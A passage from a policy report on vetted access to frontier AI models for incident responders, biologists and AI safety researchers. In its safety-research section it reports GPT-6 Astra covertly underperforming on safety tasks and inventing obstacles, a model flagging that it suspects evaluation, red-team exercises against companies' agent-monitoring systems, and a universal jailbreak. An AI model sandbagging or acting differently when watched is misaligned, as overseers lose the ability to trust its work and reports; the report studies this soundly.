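The programme's lowest tier, Defense Access, now covers incident response and includes Mythos, which would help responders. But the target for a decision is still two days, and Anthropic lists no faster category for a company under attack. Even after approval, an administrator on most products must assign access to particular people or workspaces, and customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days.

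Approval before an attack avoids nearly all of these delays. AppSec Santa (2026) describes sending Claude the same request about a computer worm before and after Anthropic approved its application. The filters blocked the first attempt, and the model answered the second. This was one practitioner's test of one request, made without the pressure of an incident, but Hugging Face's responders needed to make the same kind of request. Mitiga, a security firm, was in the programme by July 9, the day the attack began, so a company that planned ahead could have had looser filters in time.

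Even so, advance approval had gaps in July. Anthropic did not offer the programme to customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI, so responders could not have qualified through those accounts, however early they applied. The programme also required data retention, so a customer with a zero-retention agreement had to set up a separate workspace without that protection. Approval would have addressed the refusals, but responders would still have had to send live credentials to another company. Approved users can also still be wrongly refused, and a responder may find this out only when a real log triggers a refusal.

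Companies with their own security staff are best placed to benefit from vetted access, because those staff can apply before an incident and try the model on routine work. A small manufacturer or a town government may have nobody who does security work regularly, and so no reason to think about filters until something goes wrong.

Such an organisation would do better to call in a forensic firm that already has approval. Hugging Face brought in outside specialists. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work and aims to process applications in about a week, which is far too slow if the firm applies after the client calls. Firms need this approval for each service they offer but apparently not for each client, so a firm that obtained it earlier could start on a new victim's logs at once.

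### Keeping a local model ready

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable, vetted model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. They can then use it at any hour without asking for approval or sending their logs to a third party, and no developer or government can withdraw it.

Hardware is the main obstacle. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 380 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary office computer has. Hugging Face had the machines because hosting and running models is its business.

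A reader commenting on the disclosure made this point and asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be enough for smaller organisations. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, and that this "does not cost a fortune". Neither reported testing a model on a real intrusion log. A smaller model might sort routine entries well but miss a crucial command, which would be dangerous because the responders would believe they had found everything.

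Renting suitable machines for a few days is cheaper and avoids the filters of hosted models, but it sends the log to a cloud provider. This adds little risk for a company whose systems already run in that provider's cloud, but a hospital that keeps its records on its own servers would lose the second benefit that Hugging Face described.

Before relying on a downloaded model, the team should run it on the log of an old incident or a training exercise and compare its timeline with one that people have checked. This test would also reveal any refusals, which AISI's testers occasionally met even in the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The team needs to repeat the test whenever it changes models, and somebody has to keep the machines and software working between incidents that may be years apart.

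This kind of preparation is becoming part of ordinary security advice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, lists using AI to reconstruct the timeline and replacing credentials en masse among the measures that worked. A large company can get advance approval for a strong hosted model and keep a weaker local one for the first hours or the most sensitive logs. A small organisation can ask its security supplier which model it would use in an emergency, whether the supplier already has approval to use that model for client work, and where the logs would go.

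## Vetted access to biology capabilities

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Security workers blocked by Anthropic's filters could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, but biologists had no equivalent until August, when the first participants joined the Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI started a special access programme for selected institutions in 2025 and added a restricted model for life scientists in April 2026. These schemes exist for the same reason as the cyber ones, since knowledge that helps cure a disease can also help cause one. But a vaccine takes far longer to deliver than a software patch, and nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, so early access for defenders is less useful in biology and mistakes do more harm.

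### What the public models block

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of legitimate work that looks dangerous. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter because building a more precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

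An update on August 7 cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It mostly helped patients, students and clinicians, who can now ask Fable about lab results or symptoms. Researchers gained much less because requests about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still went to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* advised against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research.

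Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as far ahead of its rivals in drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that biology and chemistry questions would go to an older model. Biologists have more practical reasons to complain. The filters check everything the model reads, including attached files and search results, so a toxicologist who wants help shortening a grant application could be blocked because of a paper in the same folder. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has answered, to discourage people from probing the filters. A penetration tester pays nothing for the same kind of refusal. Anthropic justifies the biology charge by saying that the category has one of the lowest rates of false alarms.

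Both developers admit that their filters hinder legitimate research. OpenAI wrote in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic said it knew the launch filter would frustrate biologists and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. On August 27, it offered academic and nonprofit laboratories 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in *Expanding support for scientists*, but biologists and chemists could use only the Opus models for their research. Scientists can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, and Anthropic checks those applications for biosecurity risks too.

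### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Members of the Life Sciences Verification Program get access to Claude Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with biology filters designed for professional research and development. The other filters stay in place, which is the reverse of the cyber programme.

Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. In August and September, it announced that the first participants had enrolled, but did not say how many. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 in September, and the company had yet to open enrolment to other scientists. By November, Anthropic was inviting life sciences researchers to apply, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

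Mythos requests are stored for 30 days, which may worry a drug company whose unpatented molecules are trade secrets. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5.2 mentions an exemption for some members of the cyber programme but none for life scientists.

The best evidence of what members gain concerns binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target in the body. Designing one is the first step towards many drugs. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders for 12 targets, and two outside organisations tested the designs. Nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. One target was a protein of Nipah, a deadly virus that people can catch from bats. Mythos's best Nipah binder attached about ten times more strongly than the best competition entries aimed at the same site, although an outside designer had done about as well by aiming at a different part of the protein. A binder still needs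 years of testing before it can become a medicine.

The looser filters may matter more than the stronger model. On Anthropic's binder-design benchmark, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. On this task, a biologist with a less restricted Opus model would lose little by not having Mythos.

Anthropic also works directly with drug developers. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations, including Bristol Myers Squibb and Generate Biomedicines, and Anthropic's own programmes on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic wrote that it would have to improve Claude further to realise AI's potential in medicine.

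### OpenAI's four schemes

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life scientists, on April 16. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* lists the model's uses, which include analysing DNA sequences and proteins, doing medicinal chemistry, planning experiments and working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Three other schemes cover OpenAI's general models or particular groups of users.

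| Scheme | Who can get in | What OpenAI considers | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind trusted access | Eligible organisations worldwide with a business or enterprise agreement | Purpose of the research, governance, protection against misuse, security | The specialised model |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Details of the organisation and its intended uses | OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology work |
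| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | Governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Developers of biodefence tools, government partners | Vetting of each developer | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, applicants for access at launch had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure environments. The cyber schemes do not require applicants, such as penetration-testing firms, to show that their work benefits the public.

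At first, only qualified enterprise customers in the United States could apply for access to GPT-Rosalind. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* named Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among them, all large companies with compliance departments. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the model left preview on September 11 and became available worldwide to eligible organisations. Buying a subscription does not give access to the model.

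Rosalind Biodefense comes closest to the IAPS researchers' idea of promoting defenders' access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage" those who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company sponsors outside developers who use the model to build tools for pandemic preparedness, and offers federal agencies early access. Health workers could then use those tools without using the model themselves, much as clinics benefit when their software supplier runs a security scan.

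### How much the models help a would-be attacker

All these restrictions assume that a strong model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The best public test of that assumption is a trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices were randomly assigned to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered the design in advance and had the results judged independently.

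About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could also be due to chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so the help could have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit for the whole set of tasks.

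The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists over a summer, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities they could not find anywhere else. That month it also previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment. If machines do more of the hands-on lab work, novices' lack of manual skill will be less of a barrier to misuse.

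Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with expert red-teamers, automated evaluations and a tabletop exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. It concluded that the model was more capable than Mythos 5 but short of the next risk tier in its safety policy. These methods can be applied to new models within weeks, which a laboratory trial cannot, but they do not show whether anyone could carry out the resulting plan in a lab. Repeating Hong's trial with a 2026 model and including trained biologists would answer much more of that question.

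The choice of participants also matters for vetting, because novices with no laboratory are the easiest people for a vetted scheme to turn away. Anthropic also worries about skilled attackers, and cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in one of those programmes may have an excellent degree and a respectable employer, and so could pass vetting.

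### Credentials, biosafety committees and monitoring

In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This doesn't prove that any of them wanted a weapon, since "could" also covers innocent research. But a check of qualifications might well have approved them, because they were scientists. Anthropic can still act on what people do after approval. The bans that its *Usage Policy* (2026) calls universal apply to every user, and the company can suspend anyone it suspects of breaking them.

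Many research institutions have a biosafety committee, which reviews risky experiments before they start and checks that the laboratory can contain the organisms involved. In the United States, institutions that receive federal health research money for genetic engineering generally must have one. An applicant could therefore show that people outside the research team had reviewed a particular project. Cybersecurity lacks this kind of evidence, since an in-house hacking team can offer only its employer's word that somebody authorised each test. OpenAI already considers biosafety controls in its special access programme.

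However, these committees were set up mainly to prevent accidents. They ask whether an experiment could infect staff or neighbours, and have less reason to ask whether a researcher is lying about its purpose. They also review laboratory work, so a project that so far exists only on a computer may never reach them. A small startup with no federal funding may not have a committee at all, and would need another way to show that it is careful.

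A scheme can also fail on the developer's side. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Ana Maria Constantin, The Next Web, 2026) reports that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover contractors' exchanges with its models, a gap the company disclosed in its August risk report. Most of the 133 million unfiltered exchanges were presumably harmless, but Anthropic was blocking ordinary biologists' questions during some of the same months. Strict entry rules for outside researchers achieve less if the developer loses track of who else has unfiltered access.

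### Managed access to biological design tools

General models such as Claude get much of their power in biology from smaller specialised models that predict the shape of a protein or design a new one. Many of these are open, and Mythos 5.1 designed its binders with open-source tools that anyone can download. In *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude sped up more than 30 such models about fourfold on average, and that it is publishing the improved code. Earlier, Anthropic let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target, more than most protein designers can afford. The faster code helps small laboratories and anyone else who uses the tools.

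Some developers of specialised biology models already restrict who can use them or what they can do. Since late 2024, Google DeepMind has given the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how molecules fit together, only to academics who apply, and only for non-commercial use. The non-commercial condition seems aimed more at commercial rivals than at weapon makers. Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, was developed without training data from viruses that infect animals and plants. This lowers the risk without vetting anyone, but someone with the missing data could try to retrain the model on it.

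The most developed proposal for vetting comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), for which NTI interviewed more than 20 experts, proposes sorting the tools by risk. Developers would then reserve the models that add to biosecurity risk for validated users. For example, a tool that predicts the shape of known proteins might stay open to all, while one that could redesign a virus's outer coat might need an approved account. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary by a Virginia academic, discusses the framework alongside a proposal in *Science* to govern the biological data from which such tools learn.

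Setting access rules by tool spares most biologists any paperwork, but someone has to define the tiers. NTI's Jaime Yassif wrote in February that this was the next step, along with a platform to demonstrate managed access. Yassif also wants security features that users cannot easily remove, which in effect rules out publishing the weights of the riskiest tools. University laboratories make many of these tools but rarely have staff to check applicants or servers to host users. That is probably why NTI addresses funders and governments as well as developers, and why a shared platform would help. These measures cannot affect tools that people have already downloaded.

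The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces the same question with its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The users will include researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world. CEPI plans to tier access by the dual-use risk of each dataset or tool, so a health official could consult low-risk data without passing the checks that a vaccine designer working on a dangerous virus would face.

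### What early access is worth in biodefence

A software company that learns of a flaw can write a patch, and its customers can install it the same day. A vaccine maker has to test a candidate in animals and then in people, manufacture millions of doses and find staff to inject them. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Western regulators first authorised a vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast and relied on years of work on related viruses. Choosing the design took only days, so an AI model that designs better vaccines speeds up the step that was already quickest.

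A head start of a few months is therefore much less useful to a vaccine maker than to a software company. If open-weight models trailed the frontier in biology by the 4 to 7 months that AISI found for cyber tasks, a vaccine project that began on the first day of vetted access would probably still be in trials when attackers could download an equally capable model. Detectors also take time to deploy, because somebody has to build them, install them in places such as airports and sewage works, and train people to respond to an alarm.

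Vaccine makers must also guess which threat to prepare for, because nobody can list the pathogens that an attacker might choose or invent. A scan of Firefox, by contrast, produces a list of flaws that Mozilla can fix one by one. Biology defenders can avoid having to guess by investing in measures that work against many threats, such as air filtration, stockpiles of good masks and factories that can switch quickly between vaccines. These measures depend more on money and construction than on access to the strongest model.

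Attackers in biology are slow as well. A working software exploit can spread within minutes, whereas somebody with a plan for a pathogen still needs materials, a laboratory and the hands-on skills that most of Hong's volunteers lacked. Restricting a model can therefore protect people even if defenders finish nothing during the lead time, because attackers have to work without its help until the delay ends. In cybersecurity the same delay helps much less if the flaws are still there when it ends.

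Damage from biological misuse is also harder to undo than damage from a cyberattack. A hospital hit by ransomware can rebuild its systems from backups, but a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after it is detected. A developer that loosens its cyber filters too far will probably see smaller incidents first and can then tighten the filters, whereas in biology the first serious failure might be the worst. This is a good reason to admit biologists more slowly than security testers, but not to make a vaccine laboratory wait indefinitely, because delays to medicine also cause deaths.

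Faster testing and manufacturing would make early access more valuable. CEPI's goal is a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. If vaccine makers could do that, a lead of several months would be enough to protect people against a known danger, provided the laboratories were already approved for access when the lead began.

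## Access for AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers study the model itself, whereas vaccine makers and penetration testers want its answers. The researchers test whether the model does what its developer intends, whether it acts differently when nothing indicates that it is being checked, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to break them. Looser filters provide only part of the access this work needs. Developers grant the rest to a handful of organisations, on terms that also govern what those organisations can publish.

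### What the research requires

A university group studying whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test might ask it 500 questions, each in one version that looks like a test and one that doesn't. Because a model's answers vary, the group might ask each version ten times, for a total of 10,000 answers. At Anthropic's price of $125 per million generated tokens for Mythos Preview, $1,000 would buy only about 4,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each.

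The group also needs a version of the model without safeguards. When a public model refuses a dangerous request, an outsider can't tell whether it lacks the ability, was trained to refuse, or never received the request because a classifier blocked it. Developers can turn off the classifiers for one account. They can also provide a "helpful-only" model, trained to go along with almost any request.

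Recent models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes there that a question looks like a test, evaluators have direct evidence that it suspects one. This evidence is weaker if the model writes less down. According to Transformer, an AI newsletter, GPT-6 Astra relies less on written reasoning than earlier models, yet it mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made its results hard to rely on. With early access and visible reasoning, Apollo could therefore tell that something was wrong with the test, but not how the model would behave outside it.

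To find out where the behaviour came from, the group would want to retrain the model and compare copies saved at different stages of training. It would also want the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. These might contain a pattern that appears whenever the model recognises a test, even when it writes nothing about it.

| Need | Can a closed model's interface provide it? | Usual practice |
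|---|---|---|
| Credits | Yes | Small grants for researchers, free tokens for some evaluators |
| Safeguards removed | Yes | Government institutes and selected evaluators |
| Full written reasoning | Yes | Customers often see a summary; selected evaluators see the original |
| Retraining | Partly: the developer can run the training on examples the customer supplies | Choosing the method or inspecting the result requires the weights |
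| Activations | In principle | Requires the weights or a place inside the company |
| Unreleased models | Yes, if the developer agrees | A few institutes and evaluators |

Developers could provide activations through an interface like any other output, but activations might help a rival copy the model, so developers have a commercial reason to withhold them. Open-weight models give researchers everything in the table except unreleased models and the copies saved during training, which few developers publish. However, a finding about an open model may not hold for Mythos or Astra, the models the group is worried about.

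### Government institutes and outside evaluators

Two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had some of the deepest access. CAISI also tests models for the American government before release. Both work with Anthropic under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says they received early versions of the company's classifiers, models ranging from fully protected to completely unprotected, helpful-only variants, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' live scores. The teams were in touch daily at critical times.

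The institutes used this access to find a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to rebuild the architecture of its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. Testers who could see only refusals would have had a much harder time finding it. This is Anthropic's account of its own partners' work, but a company has little reason to invent failures in its own product.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has the best-documented access of any evaluator. In 2025 that access was mostly to documents. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its risk report. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also lists a three-week exercise,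 published in March, in which one of its staff attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. It has also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic looks for evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models and are independent, which rules out holding shares in the company. It announced no open application process, so a university group cannot simply apply for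 the same access.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

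Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators place inside the largest banks. SE Gyges (2026) had rejected that comparison a month earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, when Anthropic's chief executive first proposed embedding evaluators. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants, and that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

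The point about authority is hard to answer, because Anthropic can send its reviewers home, which a bank cannot do with its inspectors. The point about independence is less clear-cut. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other things, it objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it does not need Anthropic's money, though it does need Anthropic's cooperation.

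Deep access also carries a risk for the developer, since attackers could steal from each outside team that has it. METR disclosed in August that attackers had taken one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Most researchers get far less access than METR. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits for using its ordinary models, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for alignment research, the study of how to make models pursue the goals people intend. In December 2024, Anthropic announced a fellowship for safety researchers, with a planned first group of 10 to 15 people. Each fellow would receive a weekly stipend of $2,100 and about $10,000 a month for computing and other costs, enough to pay for the university group's 10,000 answers several times over. Anthropic expected fellows to work mainly with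 open-weight models and public APIs and to aim for a public paper. It did not promise them access to Claude's internals. Later rounds may have different terms.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on November 5, is its longest published look inside a developer. It examines how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, which matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model.

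METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks from August 12, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

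METR's main measurement used an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain that drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later climb, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. The figure may not carry over to messier work, because the benchmarks contain tasks with clear right answers and Anthropic's models already get close to full marks on many of them.

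METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On that guess, without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers told METR of early signs of this.

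Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

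The right to redact "any non-public information" is much broader than the narrow categories Anthropic described in October. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so older terms may have applied. If the new terms applied, the categories are broader than they appear.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. METR disclosed this and a conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

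The clearest benefit of METR's access came from comparing the public and unpublished versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a doubling. The unpublished version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under twofold, which Anthropic suspected was too high, though the company also considered a true figure above twofold plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the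 uncertainty around it, which outsiders learned about only because METR had read both versions.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators inside a company depend on employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved such contact.

OpenAI said on October 9 that an investigation had found the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called it a breach of trust. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not specify what the researchers had shared or with whom.

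The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage staff from disagreeing openly, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

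Neither side has released the messages, so the public record can't settle who is right. The two accounts are also more compatible than they seem. A researcher can remove everything that seems sensitive and still break a rule about who may send what, and a company can enforce such a rule more readily against staff whose views it finds inconvenient. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the affair as a disagreement over how employees may work with outside evaluators.

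OpenAI did not end its work with evaluators. On October 22, two weeks after the dismissals, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, stress-tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified the fixes. The exercise examined the system as it stood on or before July 21, so it doesn't show whether staff have become more guarded since October.

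Anthropic tells its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. That helps only if employees also know the limits. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the work starts, would protect employees and make it harder for a company to falsely claim a breach afterwards.

### Models that help less with safety research

Models now do a growing share of the research that produces better models, so researchers now need access to a capable assistant. Staff at the large developers can use new models before anyone outside. Outside researchers who gain access may still lag behind them, because the model may give weaker help on some subjects.

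OpenAI reported on November 4, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on some safety research. Its staff had noticed the model dropping solutions that worked and making up obstacles. The company also gave Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research.

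The older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap, so not every capable model does this. In Astra the gap widened during reinforcement learning, when training rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI could not identify the exact cause. The weaker work coincided with ethical doubts about the task. Some of those doubts make sense, because safety researchers often need to build the thing they are studying, such as a model that tries to deceive its monitor. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

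An open refusal would also have been far more useful to the researcher. A biologist blocked by a filter knows it and can apply for access or use another model, but a safety researcher who gets poor code without warning may conclude that the idea was bad and abandon it. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and an outside group with a few thousand dollars of credits is much less likely to catch it.

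Vetting doesn't fix this, because looser classifiers leave the model itself unchanged, and the gap OpenAI measured grew during training. OpenAI could train a separate version for safety work, as it did for cybersecurity, but it would need to know what caused the problem to be sure the new version didn't have it.

OpenAI compared two of its own models on coding tasks, so its figures can't show whether Mythos has the same gap or how large the gap is in other kinds of research. If the gap is common, it compounds the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic, because AI would speed up capabilities work more than safety work. The check that Anthropic cancelled might have shown whether the company was making up the difference with more computing power for safety research.

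Researchers can partly protect themselves by mixing in tasks they have already solved and watching for a drop in quality. They can also give important work to a second model from another developer, or to an open-weight model whose behaviour they can inspect. Both take time and credits, and neither helps with a problem so new that nobody knows what a good answer looks like.

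## The US government's role in deciding who gets access

Until June 2026, American developers mostly decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. On June 12 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even from defenders the company had already approved. Two weeks later, at officials' request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reached the public within weeks, but the government kept a say in who gets early or special access, under rules it had not published by mid-October.

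### The executive order and the memorandum

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on June 2. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get access next.

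The government can have early access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners", which can delay vetted defenders as well as the public. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a rejected May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. AISI found in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. If that gap holds, a 30-day wait could use up a quarter of a four-month lead, and a 90-day wait three quarters of it. Less of the lead may be lost in practice, since a developer can show officials a model while it is still running its own tests.

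Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the government's own use of AI. In it, Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". They must also make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on. Vetted access relies on the developer being able to cut off any user, so Trump is demanding terms that other approved users don't get. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

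### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched both models on June 9. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, it received a letter that barred foreign nationals from using either one, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was suspending everyone's access to both models to comply. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

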